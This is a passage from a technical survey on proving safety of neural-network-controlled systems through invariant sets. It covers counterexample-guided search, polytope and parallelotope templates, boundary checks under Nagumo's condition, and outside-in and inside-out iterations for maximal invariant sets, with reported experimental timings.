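A failed check often produces a state x in S that the loop maps outside S. This counterexample also rules out other candidates, because a valid set must either exclude x or include F(x). In the scalar example, the check fails at c = 2.5 because the loop moves 2.5 to 2.75, so c must be either below 2.5 or at least 2.75.

With more facets, there are more ways to exclude x. In the example with two variables, the corner (1, 1) moves to (1.4, 0.5), so a valid box must have a < 1, b < 1, or a ≥ 1.4. In general, a polytope with m facets can exclude x in m ways or include F(x), so each counterexample has m + 1 alternatives. Ten counterexamples for an octagon allow up to 9¹⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, though many contradict each other.

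The search is simpler for Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like functions V whose value falls along every trajectory. Every set V(x) ≤ ρ is then invariant. If V is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the condition V(F(x)) < V(x) at a single state x is a linear inequality in the weights. Each counterexample therefore rules out all weights on one side of a hyperplane, with no alternatives to consider.

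*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* uses such cuts for neural controllers. One program proposes weights and another checks them by mixed-integer programming. Simply alternating between the two may go on forever, with each counterexample removing only a small part of the remaining candidates. The paper prevents this by choosing each proposal near the centre of the remaining weights, so that every cut removes a substantial part of them. This guarantees termination as long as the valid weights fill some volume instead of a single point or a thin sheet.

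Polytopes correspond to Lyapunov functions that are the maximum of m linear functions. In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) study systems that switch between linear laws of motion and prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a system has a Lyapunov function with m pieces. Their first algorithm either finds one or shows that none exists, but it may never finish. A second version adds a cutting-plane rule and always finishes. Their method searches for the directions as well as the offsets, so it does not depend on a good template, but the search is harder.

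### Where the directions come from

Some templates give no invariant set at any size. Take the loop that rotates the plane by 45° and scales distances by 0.9, and consider a box of width w and height h. The smallest box around its image has width and height 0.64(w + h). For the original box to be invariant, w and h must each be at least this large, so their sum must be at least 1.27(w + h), which is impossible unless both are zero. A regular octagon centred on the origin, however, is invariant under this loop at every size.

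Most authors choose the directions by hand. Bacci and colleagues did so for the cruise controller, where the crucial direction was the distance between the cars. In *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation*, Kapur, Zhan and Zhao (2013) spread the directions evenly around a circle, and they remark that the shape of the template determines how likely their procedure is to succeed. More directions allow the set to take more shapes, but each one adds another maximization to every check.

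A calculation near the resting point can suggest better directions. With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, the loop is exactly linear around a resting point that does not lie on a kink. The eigenvectors of the transposed matrix then give combinations of the state variables that evolve independently. In the example with two variables, these are y and p = x + 1.25y, which follow

p⁺ = 0.9p,  y⁺ = 0.5y.

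Both shrink at every step, so any parallelogram |p| ≤ α, |y| ≤ β is invariant, whatever its proportions.

The shape of the set can decide whether a proof exists. Suppose the initial states now satisfy |x| ≤ 0.5 and |y| ≤ 0.5, and safety still requires |x| ≤ 2. An invariant box needs a ≥ 2.5, so it contains unsafe states. The parallelogram with α = 1.125 and β = 0.5 contains the initial states and reaches only |x| = 1.75, which completes the proof.

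If the eigenvalues are complex, the loop rotates the state, and no pair of fixed directions works as well. A regular polygon with N sides is invariant for any angle of rotation if each step scales distances by at most cos(π/N). For an octagon this limit is 0.92, which is high enough for the example above. A loop that scales distances by 0.99 may need 23 sides. Away from the resting point, other neurons switch on or off and the loop follows different linear laws, so directions that work near that point may not work for a large set.

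In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) take the facet directions from the network's own layers. If a layer computes y = Wx + b and W has an inverse, a facet with direction c in the layer's input becomes a facet with direction cW⁻¹ in its output. If W has no inverse, they use its pseudo-inverse. When the layer has more outputs than inputs, its output set is flat in some directions, and they add a pair of facets for each of these directions. After each ReLU, they add facets for the condition that no output is negative.

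This produces many directions, so they delete near-duplicates. They apply the procedure to the network, take the directions for the linear plant separately, and combine the two lists. Branch and bound computes the offsets.

For a double integrator controlled by a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, this took 74 maximizations and 10 seconds, and the sets were much tighter than those of two tools with fixed directions. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, 426 maximizations took 214 seconds, and the sets were still tight after 12 steps. One of the fixed-direction tools took 19 seconds and the other took 2,170 seconds.

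The method is for finite horizons, and its directions change from step to step. An invariance check compares a set with its image, so it needs the same directions before and after the step. A tool could take the directions from one pass through the network, keep them fixed and search for offsets, but directions that describe the next set well may not be good for an invariant set.

### Curved sets from an invertible network

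The parallelogram becomes an ordinary box if the coordinates are p and y instead of x and y. Strongly nonlinear loops may need a curved change of coordinates, and Song and colleagues train a neural network to find one. They keep the controller fixed, as a regulator would have to when certifying a vendor's product. They found invariant sets for all 45 controllers they tested.

The coordinate change T is an invertible network, which has an exact inverse T⁻¹. In the standard design that they cite, each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged. It stretches and shifts the others by amounts that it computes from the unchanged ones. To undo a layer, it is enough to compute the same amounts again and reverse the operation. In the new coordinates z = T(x), the loop becomes

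z⁺ = T(F(T⁻¹(z))).

Resizing keeps the coordinates fixed and adjusts the set. Song and colleagues instead fix the set as the cube in which every coordinate of z lies between −1 and 1, and adjust T until the loop appears to map this cube into itself. They then use α,β-CROWN to check whether it does.

#### Training

To measure how badly the cube fails to be invariant during training, Song and colleagues simulate three steps from a starting point z in the cube and record the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The deviation ν(z) is the amount by which this value exceeds 0.995, or zero if it doesn't. One step would be enough for a proof, but three give the training more information for a moderate amount of extra computation. Using 0.995 as the threshold aims for a slightly smaller cube, which leaves the margin that α,β-CROWN needs.

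Each round of training uses four groups of points. The numbers in the table are for the pendulum and the cart-pole. For a simple aircraft model with six state variables, they are 16 times as large.

| Points | Number per round | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random points inside the cube | 4,096 | 30 |
| Random points on its boundary | 4,096 | 120 |
| Points that a gradient search moves towards larger deviations | 2,048 | 80 |
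| Boundary points with large deviations in earlier rounds | up to 2,048 | 220 |

For each group, the loss is the average of ν² over the worst quarter of the points plus 0.15 times the average over the whole group. The total deviation loss is the weighted sum of the four group losses. Emphasizing the worst points makes sense because a single state that leaves the cube makes the check fail, however good the average is.

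The printed definition of the boundary includes only the faces where a coordinate equals 1, not those where it equals −1. If the code follows this definition, half of the faces get no boundary points and depend on the other groups of points. This could make training less effective, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because the final check covers the whole cube.

A second term in the loss is 5 times the squared distance between T⁻¹(0), the state that T maps to the centre of the cube, and a preferred centre that an expert chooses. The expert also chooses a preferred width for each state variable, and the method uses these widths to rescale the states before they enter the network.

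Training can end early. If three or five rounds in a row, depending on the plant, pass without any training point leaving the full cube, a gradient search looks for new points that leave it. If it finds none, training stops and the formal check begins.

#### Why the result is a proof

Let Q be the cube and S = T⁻¹(Q) the corresponding set of original states. Suppose α,β-CROWN proves that the loop in the new coordinates maps Q into itself. The proof that S is invariant has three steps:

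1. Take any state x in S. Its new coordinates z = T(x) lie in Q.
2. One step of the transformed loop leads to T(F(T⁻¹(z))) = T(F(x)), which lies in Q by the check.
3. Applying T⁻¹ shows that F(x) lies in T⁻¹(Q), which is S.

The original loop therefore maps S into itself. The argument doesn't depend on how well the training went. If T is poor, the check fails and the method reports failure without producing another candidate.

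The proof relies on T⁻¹ being the exact inverse of T. This holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer makes the two slightly inconsistent, so the same caution about margins applies here as for other checks.

α,β-CROWN requires a box as its input set, and the inverse lets it use Q directly. The verifier therefore spends no time on states outside the curved set, which a tool would otherwise have to enclose in a larger box, as it does for polytopes. However, the verifier has to bound T⁻¹, the controller, the plant and T in sequence, and each additional layer can loosen the bounds.

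#### From an invariant set to a safety proof

The loss does not account for initial or unsafe states, so an invariant set from this method may leave out some initial states or contain some unsafe ones. The loss also does not reward larger sets. Arbitrarily small invariant sets usually exist around a stable resting point, so training may reduce the deviation by shrinking S. The preferred widths set the initial scale, but T can change it during training.

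If the initial states form a box and the safe states form a polytope, two more runs of the verifier could complete a safety proof. One would show that T maps every initial state into Q, and the other would show that T⁻¹ maps every point of Q to a safe state. Song and colleagues evaluate invariance, running time and the size and position of the sets, but they do not evaluate safety for particular unsafe states.

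A physical plant keeps moving between controller updates, but the check covers only the states at the updates, so a trajectory could briefly leave S in between. To rule out an accident, one has to bound this movement, enlarge S by the bound and show that the enlarged set contains no unsafe state. Song and colleagues argue that the enlargement becomes negligible for most physical plants if the controller updates often enough.

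## Checking only the boundary in continuous time

The one-step check has to cover the whole set, because a state that jumps from step to step can start deep inside the set and land outside it. If the controller reacts continuously, the loop follows a differential equation instead,

ẋ = F(x) = f(x, π(x)),

where F now gives the state's rate of change. The state moves along an unbroken path and can leave a closed set only by crossing its boundary. A tool can therefore ignore the interior and check only which way the state moves on the boundary. If the controller updates only at sampling instants, the proof also needs a bound on how far the state can move between updates.

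### Nagumo's condition

Nagumo's condition requires the motion at every boundary point of S to point inward or along the boundary. For a polytope {x : Cx ≤ c}, this means

Cᵢ·F(x) ≤ 0 for every facet i and every x on that facet.

At a corner, the inequality has to hold for every facet that meets there.

For a set with a curved boundary, S = {x : g(x) ≤ 0}, the usual test checks that g does not increase along the motion wherever g(x) = 0. Ghorbal and Sogokon warn that this test requires the gradient of g to be non-zero on the boundary. For example, x ≤ 0 and x³ ≤ 0 describe the same set, and if ẋ = 1, the state leaves this set at 0. The test correctly fails with g(x) = x, but it passes with g(x) = x³ because x³ has slope 0 at that point.

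The loop must also have only one possible trajectory from each state. As Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nagumo-Type Characterization of Forward Invariance for Constrained Systems*, Nagumo's original theorem guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each state stays in the set. For example, the system ẋ = √|x| satisfies Nagumo's condition on the set x ≤ 0 because the velocity at 0 is zero. One trajectory from 0 stays there forever, but x = t²/4 also solves the equation and leaves the set.

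Such cases cannot occur if F is locally Lipschitz, which means that near any point the difference between F(x) and F(y) is at most a constant times the distance between x and y. The function √|x| is not locally Lipschitz at 0, where it is infinitely steep. For a locally Lipschitz F, a closed set is invariant exactly when it satisfies Nagumo's condition. ReLU networks have bounded slopes, so a loop with a smooth plant and a ReLU controller is locally Lipschitz.

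Reynaud and colleagues study the further complication of a model that holds only inside some region. A test that skips the boundary points of S on the edge of this region is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, unless the two boundaries meet in a suitable way. They give examples in which the trajectories leave S through exactly one of the skipped points.

### The scalar example in continuous time

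A continuous-time counterpart of the scalar example is

ẋ = x − 2 clip(x, −1, 1).

Holding ẋ constant for half a unit of time gives x + 0.5ẋ = 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1), which is the discrete-time loop. The resting points are again 0 and ±2.

To check [−c, c], a tool needs only the two end points. At x = c, the rate of change is −c if c ≤ 1 and c − 2 if c > 1, so the interval passes for every c up to 2, which is the true limit. Simple interval arithmetic finds this limit, though it could not certify any interval in discrete time. It works here because the face x = c is a single point, so the tool cannot pair it with control inputs from other states.

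With more than one state variable, each face of a box fixes one coordinate and leaves the others free. Separate bounds on the network and the plant can then fail again, as they did for some boxes in the two-variable loop of Jafarpour and colleagues. The problem is milder than in discrete time, but a good tool still has to analyse the network and plant together.

### A single inequality that certifies a box

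Harapanahalli and colleagues do this with linear bounds on the network. Let a and b be the vectors of lower and upper limits of a box. Bound propagation provides a matrix K and vectors p and q such that

Kx + p ≤ π(x) ≤ Kx + q for every x in the box.

For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu, the motion is then (A + BK)x plus B times some vector between p and q. Adding the matrices before applying interval arithmetic lets terms in A and BK cancel. For a nonlinear plant, the method replaces A and B with intervals that contain all the partial derivatives of f on the box, and expands f around one point of the box. Disturbances add another interval. The result is a closed-loop inclusion function, which turns a box of states into guaranteed bounds on the motion.

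The method applies this function to each face separately. For each variable i, it computes two numbers:

- Lᵢ(a, b), a lower bound on ẋᵢ on the face where xᵢ = aᵢ
- Uᵢ(a, b), an upper bound on ẋᵢ on the face where xᵢ = bᵢ

If every Lᵢ is at least 0 and every Uᵢ is at most 0, the motion never points outward and the box is invariant. Harapanahalli and colleagues write these 2n conditions as one vector inequality. Every invariant box satisfies this inequality if the bounds are exact, and a MILP can compute exact bounds for a linear plant and a small ReLU network.

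The same numbers also define a new differential equation, the embedding system:

ȧᵢ = Lᵢ(a, b),  ḃᵢ = Uᵢ(a, b).

The embedding system's state is a box, and each face moves at the rate of its bound. If the first box passes the test and the bounds are monotone, every later box is also invariant and lies inside the earlier ones. A face never moves back outward, because if its bound reaches zero it stops, and any further shrinking of the other sides can only tighten the bound and push the face inward. The boxes converge to a limit box, and so does every trajectory that starts in the first box.

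In the scalar example, the right end of the interval follows ḃ = b − 2 clip(b, −1, 1). If the interval starts as [−1.8, 1.8], its right end moves to 1.46 after one unit of time and 0.68 after two. Running the equation backwards gives larger invariant intervals, with right ends of 1.93 and 1.97, as long as the boxes still pass the test.

### Parallelotopes and the leader-follower experiment

For many mechanical systems, no box is invariant under any controller. Let s be a position, v a velocity and u a force, with ṡ = v and v̇ = u. Any box around the origin includes states at the upper position limit with a positive velocity. From these states, the position increases past the limit whatever the force, because the force directly changes only the velocity.

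A linear change of coordinates, like the one in the previous section, solves this problem. With the controller u = −2s − 3v, the combinations p = 2s + v and q = s + v satisfy ṗ = −p and q̇ = −2q, so every parallelogram |p| ≤ α, |q| ≤ β is invariant.

In general, the method chooses an invertible matrix T, sets y = Tx and looks for an invariant box in y. In the original coordinates this box is a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. The method adds a first layer to the network that multiplies y by T⁻¹, and it still computes bounds on the plant's derivatives in the original coordinates. Harapanahalli and colleagues found that rewriting the plant's equations in y often makes them so complicated that interval arithmetic gives poor bounds. To choose T, they linearize the loop at a resting point and take the directions that evolve independently, as in the example.

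The test system consists of two vehicles moving in a plane, a leader and a follower, with eight state variables in total. A ReLU network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader. It was trained on 5.7 million examples from a predictive controller that drives the vehicle to the origin around four circular obstacles. A simple linear controller makes the second vehicle follow the first. The vehicles' accelerations are limited, and a small disturbance acts on each of them.

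Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds. The embedding system then produced a nested family of 93 invariant sets in 40.28 seconds. Ninety of the steps went inwards, so the backward run could have added only about two larger sets.

The speed is impressive for eight dimensions, but the first set is small. It keeps the leader's position within 0.06 of its resting point in each direction, while the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away. The proof shows that the vehicles stay near the resting point once they are there, but it does not cover the part of the journey where the leader has to avoid the obstacles.

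### Linear plants and a finite list of boundary points

For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, the boundary check can be exact without any optimization. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, cut each facet of a polytope along the kinks of the network. The network is linear on each piece, so Cᵢ·F(x) is a linear function plus a constant, and its maximum lies at a corner. The polytope is therefore invariant exactly when Cᵢ·F(x) ≤ 0 at every corner of every piece.

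The safe set may also have holes. To prove that the loop never enters a polytopic obstacle from outside, the tool reverses the inequality and checks it at the corners of the pieces on the obstacle's surface. One run can show that a robot stays in a room and avoids the obstacles in it, even though the safe set is not convex.

To find the pieces, the algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and divides the state space into regions on which the network is linear. It can discard any region that doesn't touch the boundary before dividing it further. Jouret and colleagues measured the cost on a 2016 laptop, using a robot in a two-dimensional room with two obstacles and a chain of wagons connected by springs:

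| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Linear regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 32 | 125 | 28 s |
| Robot | 2 | 128 | 477 | 307 s |
| Robot | 2 | 512 | 1,835 | 4,541 s |
| Wagons | 2 | 16 | 37 | 6 s |
| Wagons | 4 | 16 | 253 | 62 s |
| Wagons | 6 | 16 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| Wagons | 8 | 16 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

The number of regions grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons for the robot, but much faster with the number of state variables. The wagon results do not prove safety, because none of the four sets can be invariant. Each wagon's position must stay between 0 and 1, and its speed may be as large as its position. Each set therefore includes states where a wagon is at position 1 and still moving outwards, which is the same problem that boxes have for mechanical systems. The running times are still informative, because the published algorithm checks every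 corner even after it finds a violation.

### Sets whose boundary is itself a ReLU network

A ReLU network h can also describe the set, as S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. Such sets can have complicated shapes, and their boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at edges and corners. h has no gradient where pieces meet, which makes it difficult to decide what to check there. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a slope at its kink, which is not a rigorous basis for a proof. Another earlier method checked every combination of regions that meet on the boundary, up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations for k regions.

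Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the edges and corners need no separate check. Suppose h(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ on region i. The set is invariant exactly when

wᵢ·F(x) ≥ 0 for every x on the boundary in region i,

for each region that contributes a flat piece of full size, such as a line segment in two dimensions or a polygon in three. A region that touches the boundary only at an edge or corner doesn't count.

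This condition is necessary even at a corner that points into S, like the corner of an obstacle. At points beside the corner, on each flat piece, the motion has to satisfy that piece's inequality. Since F is continuous, both inequalities must also hold at the corner, even though a motion starting there could violate one of them and still stay out of the obstacle.

The theorem requires h to be zero only on the boundary of S, so h cannot be zero throughout a region. To find the pieces, the algorithm starts from one state inside S and one outside and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from each region to its neighbours along the boundary. If the boundary is connected, this finds every piece. For a linear system, checking a piece takes one linear program. For a nonlinear one, the algorithm first searches for a violating state and, if it finds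 none, uses the solver dReal to try to prove that none exists.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks as barrier certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Their method proved 17 correct and 7 wrong. The method that checks combinations of regions confirmed only 5, all in two dimensions, and it cannot prove a certificate wrong. Their method took from 4 seconds for 32 neurons in two dimensions to almost nine hours for 24 neurons in six dimensions.

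The only network in these experiments describes the set. The theorem also covers neural feedback loops, because it applies to any locally Lipschitz F. With a linear plant and a ReLU controller, a tool could divide each flat piece further along the controller's kinks and still need only linear programs. The number of pieces would grow with the size of both networks.

### Training the controller together with the set

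All the methods above take the controller as given. If engineers can still change it, they can train it with the aim of making the loop pass the boundary check. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) choose a polytope in advance and train the network until the polytope is provably invariant.

Their polytopes can have more pairs of facets than there are state variables, so a change of coordinates cannot turn them into boxes. Instead, they add coordinates. For the mechanical system with u = −2s − 3v, consider the hexagon

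|s| ≤ 1,  |v| ≤ 1,  |s + v| ≤ 1.

With y₁ = s, y₂ = v and y₃ = s + v, the hexagon becomes a three-dimensional box restricted to the plane y₃ = y₁ + y₂. On each face of the box, the method uses this equation to narrow the ranges of the other coordinates. On the face y₁ = 1, for example, y₃ ≤ 1 implies y₂ ≤ 0. The velocity is therefore never positive there, so the position cannot increase, and the hexagon avoids the problem that makes boxes fail.

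The tool also has to recover s and v from the three coordinates, which it can do in many ways because one coordinate is redundant. On the face y₃ = 1, the sum s + v changes at a rate of −2. The standard choice, the pseudo-inverse, gives an upper bound of −4/3, while taking v = y₂ and s = y₃ − y₂ gives the exact value. All choices agree on the plane, but interval arithmetic also considers points off it. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore let training adjust this choice along with the network, and they report that doing so is crucial in practice.

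The training loss adds up, over all facets, the amount by which each bound fails to point inward with a margin ε:

ReLU(Uᵢ + ε) + ReLU(−Lᵢ + ε).

The sum is zero once every facet has the required margin. A second term can train the network for its actual task, such as imitating another controller. After each training step, the program evaluates the bounds and stops training once they prove invariance.

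One experiment uses a Segway model with three state variables and an uncertainty of 2 per cent in each of 11 physical parameters. The network learns to imitate a standard linear controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan compare their method with FI-ODE, which trains the network first and then verifies an invariant set by sampling its boundary:

| Method | Total time | Volume of the invariant set |
|---|---|---|
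| Polytope training | 150 s, of which 139 s for compiling the program | 0.00152 |
| FI-ODE | 2,758 s | 0.158 |

Training with the polytope was 18 times faster than with FI-ODE, but the resulting set has only about a hundredth of the volume, or roughly a fifth of the width in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because FI-ODE can shape it during training, while their polytope stays fixed.

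The other experiment tests control of a platoon of vehicles, each with a position and a velocity. All vehicles use the same network, which has three layers of 32 neurons, and disturbances change the force on each vehicle by up to 10 per cent. Training took 7 seconds for 4 vehicles and 1,040 seconds for 28 vehicles, which have 56 state variables in total. Compiling took another 36 and 478 seconds, respectively.

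The platoon has 56 dimensions, far more than any other experiment in this section, but its structure makes the check easier. The polytope limits each vehicle separately, with a hexagon like the one above, and each vehicle reacts to at most two others, so the check for any one facet involves at most six state variables. The shape of the hexagon also matters, because training cannot change how a vehicle's velocity affects its position. For the first vehicle, the limits are 0.1 for position and velocity and 0.08 for their sum. At position 0.1, the velocity is then at most −0.02, which provides exactly the margin ε that the loss requires. If the limit on the sum were 0.1, the velocity there could be zero, and training could not produce the margin.

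## The largest invariant set inside the safe states

The invariant sets in the experiments so far were often small. For example, the parallelotope for the two vehicles kept the leader within 0.06 of its resting point. A small set may mean that the method missed most of the states from which the loop is safe, or that few such states exist. Comparing it with the largest invariant set inside the safe states would show which is true, and a simple procedure approximates that largest set from outside.

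### Why a largest set exists

Any union of invariant sets is invariant, because each state in the union lies in one of the sets, and the loop keeps it in that set. The union of all invariant sets that contain only safe states is therefore invariant. It also contains only safe states and includes every other set of this kind, so it is the largest one.

The largest invariant set inside the safe states consists of exactly the states from which the loop stays safe forever, because those states form an invariant set. The loop is therefore safe from all its initial states exactly when this set contains them.

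Taking the union of invariant sets that a tool has already found can also produce a larger one. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) computes several invariant sets by varying one setting of the search, then certifies their union without further optimization. The union is at least as large as the largest of these sets.

The drawback is that a union of convex sets is usually not convex, and adding points to make it convex can destroy invariance. The loop x+ = 3 − 2|x| maps both −1 and 1 to 1, so the set {−1, 1} is invariant, but the loop maps 0, which lies between them, to 3. Linear loops avoid this problem because they map the average of two states to the average of their next states.

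### Removing states from the outside in

Let S(0) be the set of all safe states, and repeat

S(k + 1) = {x in S(k) : F(x) in S(k)}.

Each round removes the states that leave the current set in one step. S(k) therefore contains the states from which the loop stays safe for at least k steps. In the scalar example, the upper end of the interval goes from 5 to 4, then 3.33, 2.89 and 2.59. Its distance from 2 shrinks by a third in every round, so it approaches 2 without reaching it.

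No round can remove a state of the largest invariant set, so every S(k) is an outer bound on that set. From any initial state outside S(k), the loop becomes unsafe within k steps, so the bound can be used to disprove safety. Even a tight outer bound cannot prove safety, because it may contain states from which the loop becomes unsafe later. In the scalar example, every S(k) contains such states just above 2. The iteration proves safety only if some round removes nothing, so that S(k + 1) = S(k). S(k) is then the largest invariant set inside the safe states.

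The iteration does end for many linear loops, including any stable loop whose safe set is a bounded polytope with the resting point in its interior. From some step m onward, every trajectory that starts in the polytope stays inside it, so a trajectory that is safe until then is safe forever. *On maximal positive invariant set computation for rank-deficient linear systems* (2026) calls the resulting set a popular tool, often used as the terminal set in model predictive control. The scalar example has no such m, because trajectories that start just above 2 can take arbitrarily long to become unsafe.

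Requiring slightly more than invariance is one way to make the iteration end. Each round keeps only the states that the loop maps into 0.99·S(k), the current interval shrunk by 1 per cent. Once S(k + 1) contains 0.99·S(k), the loop maps S(k + 1) into itself and the iteration can stop. In the scalar example this happens in the eleventh round, which gives the invariant interval [−1.992, 1.992].

No such trick can work for every loop, because safety is undecidable for loops with ReLU controllers. Schilling and Zimmermann showed that this holds even for networks with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs can grow. They also proved that, for a class of plants that includes those switching between linear laws of motion, an algorithm can always detect that a loop is unsafe, although it may run forever on a safe one.

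### Exact computation for ReLU loops

To calculate S(k + 1) exactly, a tool needs the regions on which the loop is linear. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, find them by moving from each region to its neighbours:

1. Run the network on one state and record which neurons are on. Each neuron then contributes one linear inequality, and together these inequalities describe the region around the state.
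2. Discard the inequalities that the others already imply, using at most one linear program for each. The rest form the region's facets.
3. For each facet, work out which neurons switch there. Only neurons whose own switching boundary coincides with the facet can change.
4. Repeat for every new region until none is left.

On each region the loop has the form F(x) = Cx + d. It maps a state x in the region into a polyhedron {y : Ay ≤ b} exactly when ACx ≤ b − Ad, so going back one step takes only a matrix multiplication for each pair of a region and a polyhedron. S(k + 1) is the union of the resulting sets, intersected with S(k).

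The scalar example has three regions, and the first round gives the intervals [−4, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 4]. If the tool never merges neighbouring intervals, each round adds two more, so after 20 rounds it uses 41 intervals to describe a set that is one interval.

Vincent and Schwager applied the outside-in iteration to a network with 217 regions that models a pendulum with a motor. The motor's torque was still to be chosen, so the result is a control-invariant set. In the MPT3 toolbox, the iteration converged after 61 steps and 10 hours to a union of 958 polyhedra.

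The set has three separate parts, so a search for a single convex set could not have found it. Gravity pulls on the pendulum with a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres, and the motor provides at most 5, so the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 31° of the upright or the hanging position. In the model, the pendulum cannot swing through the lowest point, so there is one part around the upright position and one on each side of the hanging position.

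The first limit is the number of regions, which Vincent and Schwager estimate grows roughly like the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension. Networks with a few hundred neurons can have a million regions. Their largest loop, which steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, has only two state variables, but finding its 93,298 regions took 44 hours. The second limit is the growing number of polyhedra, which makes each backward step take more computation than the last.

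### Growing a set from the inside

For the aircraft, Vincent and Schwager ran the iteration in the opposite direction. They started from a small invariant set around each of the loop's two stable resting points and repeatedly added the states that the loop maps into the current set. Each new set is invariant because it contains the previous set, and one step of the loop takes all its states into that previous set. The computation can stop at any time and still leave a valid result. After 51 steps, the two sets together consisted of 13,805 polyhedra.

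In the scalar example, ten rounds of the inside-out iteration from [−1, 1] certify [−1.983, 1.983], while ten rounds of the outside-in iteration show that the largest invariant set lies inside [−2.052, 2.052]. Running both shows how much, at most, the certified set could still grow. The inside-out iteration can miss states, such as the fixed points at ±2, because it finds only those from which the loop eventually enters the starting set.

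A backward step sometimes needs to search only a small part of the regions. If the loop is invertible and its inverse is continuous, the states that it maps into a connected set also form a connected set, so the search can start from a region containing one of them and explore only neighbouring regions. Vincent and Schwager found that several of their trained networks, including the aircraft loop, have this property, although nobody had trained them for it. For ten steps of an oscillator model, the search visited only 2,735 of the 33,946 regions, which cut the time from 16 minutes to 1.

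### Plants modelled by networks

Engineers also train networks as models of the plant, x+ = f(x, u), and choose the controller later. They then need to know which states some controller could keep safe. The union argument still works, so there is a largest control-invariant set. The outside-in iteration now keeps a state if some allowed input leads back into the set, which is the iteration Bertsekas studied in 1972.

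With finitely many states and inputs, this iteration always ends, as Bertsekas noted in *Infinite-Time Reachability*. Real plants have infinitely many of both, so one remedy is to divide the state space into boxes and, for each box, look for a single input that works for every state in it.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, do this for ReLU networks. Their algorithm starts with the safe states as a union of boxes and tests each box in two steps:

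1. Interval arithmetic computes where the box could go under all allowed inputs. If none of these states lies in the current set, the box fails.
2. Otherwise, a MILP treats the input u as an unknown and passes the whole box through the network. Three binary variables per neuron record whether the neuron is off, on or switching within the box. Further constraints require the resulting box to avoid every part of the state space that the algorithm has already removed.

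If the MILP has a solution, the algorithm keeps the box together with its input. Otherwise, it splits the box and tests the halves, down to a smallest cell size, and removes cells of that size that still fail. Each round either removes at least one cell or ends the computation, so the number of rounds is at most the number of cells plus one.

The test problem is a car that has to stay in its lane while driving at 6 metres per second. The model has two state variables, roughly the sideways positions of the car's rear and front, and 12 hidden neurons. With steering angles of up to 5° and a grid of 32 by 32 cells, the iteration ended after 27 rounds, far below the limit of 1,025. It solved 5,478 MILPs in about seven minutes. A grid of 64 by 64 cells gave a larger set. With steering angles of up to 20°, the whole safe box was control-invariant.

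The set then serves as a constraint in model predictive control, which can fail if no allowed plan exists. Li, Wei and colleagues require the first predicted state of every plan to lie in the set. From any state in the set, some input keeps the next state in the set, so an allowed plan always exists. In simulation, the car stayed in its lane while following a reference that switched between the lane's two edges. Computing each plan took 7 of the 100 milliseconds available.

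The proof applies only to the network and doesn't cover the equations it imitates. In tests, the squared difference between the two stayed below 0.00012, which corresponds to about 1.1 centimetres per step. An error of this size could push the real car out of the set, so a proof for the car would have to treat the error as a disturbance. The grid also becomes too large in higher dimensions, because six state variables at this resolution would need about a billion cells.

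### Sorting boxes into inside, outside and undetermined

The method of Li, Wei and colleagues does not show whether a removed box lies outside the largest control-invariant set. A box may be removed because the bounds are loose or because its states need different inputs. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) therefore run a second computation in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, which classes a box as outside if every allowed input takes all of its states either out of the safe region or into boxes already classed as outside. Boxes that neither computation settles remain undetermined.

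The method can be tried on the scalar plant x+ = 1.5x + u with inputs of up to 2, whose largest control-invariant set is [−4, 4]. The table shows the upper half of the safe interval [−5, 5]:

| Cells in total | Inside | Undetermined | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 | none |
| 16 | 0 to 3.75 | 3.75 to 5 | none |
| 64 | 0 to 3.91 | 3.91 to 4.38 | 4.38 to 5 |
| 256 | 0 to 3.98 | 3.98 to 4.10 | 4.10 to 5 |

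Ye and colleagues also replace the MILP with a short list of inputs to try. For each box of states, they compute lower and upper bounds on the next state that are linear in the input u. As u changes, the box between these bounds moves through the state space. Whether it fits into the current set can change only when one of its sides crosses a grid line. Each crossing corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space, and these hyperplanes divide the allowed inputs into finitely many regions, so it is enough to test one input from each region.

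In the grid of 16 cells, an input u moves the cell [3.125, 3.75] to [4.6875 + u, 5.625 + u]. The endpoints of this interval cross grid lines at u = −1.875, −1.5625 and −0.9375, which divide the inputs into four ranges. When the current set is [−3.75, 3.75], testing the midpoint of each range shows that only inputs between −2 and −1.875 move the whole cell into the set.

The method bounds the network by bound propagation and any part of the plant with known equations by Taylor expansion. It can therefore handle tanh networks as well as ReLU networks, and a GPU can process many boxes at once. Ye and colleagues prove that the inside set is control-invariant at every resolution, that the outside boxes contain no state of the largest set, and that both computations terminate. They do not prove that the undetermined band shrinks to nothing as the grid gets finer.

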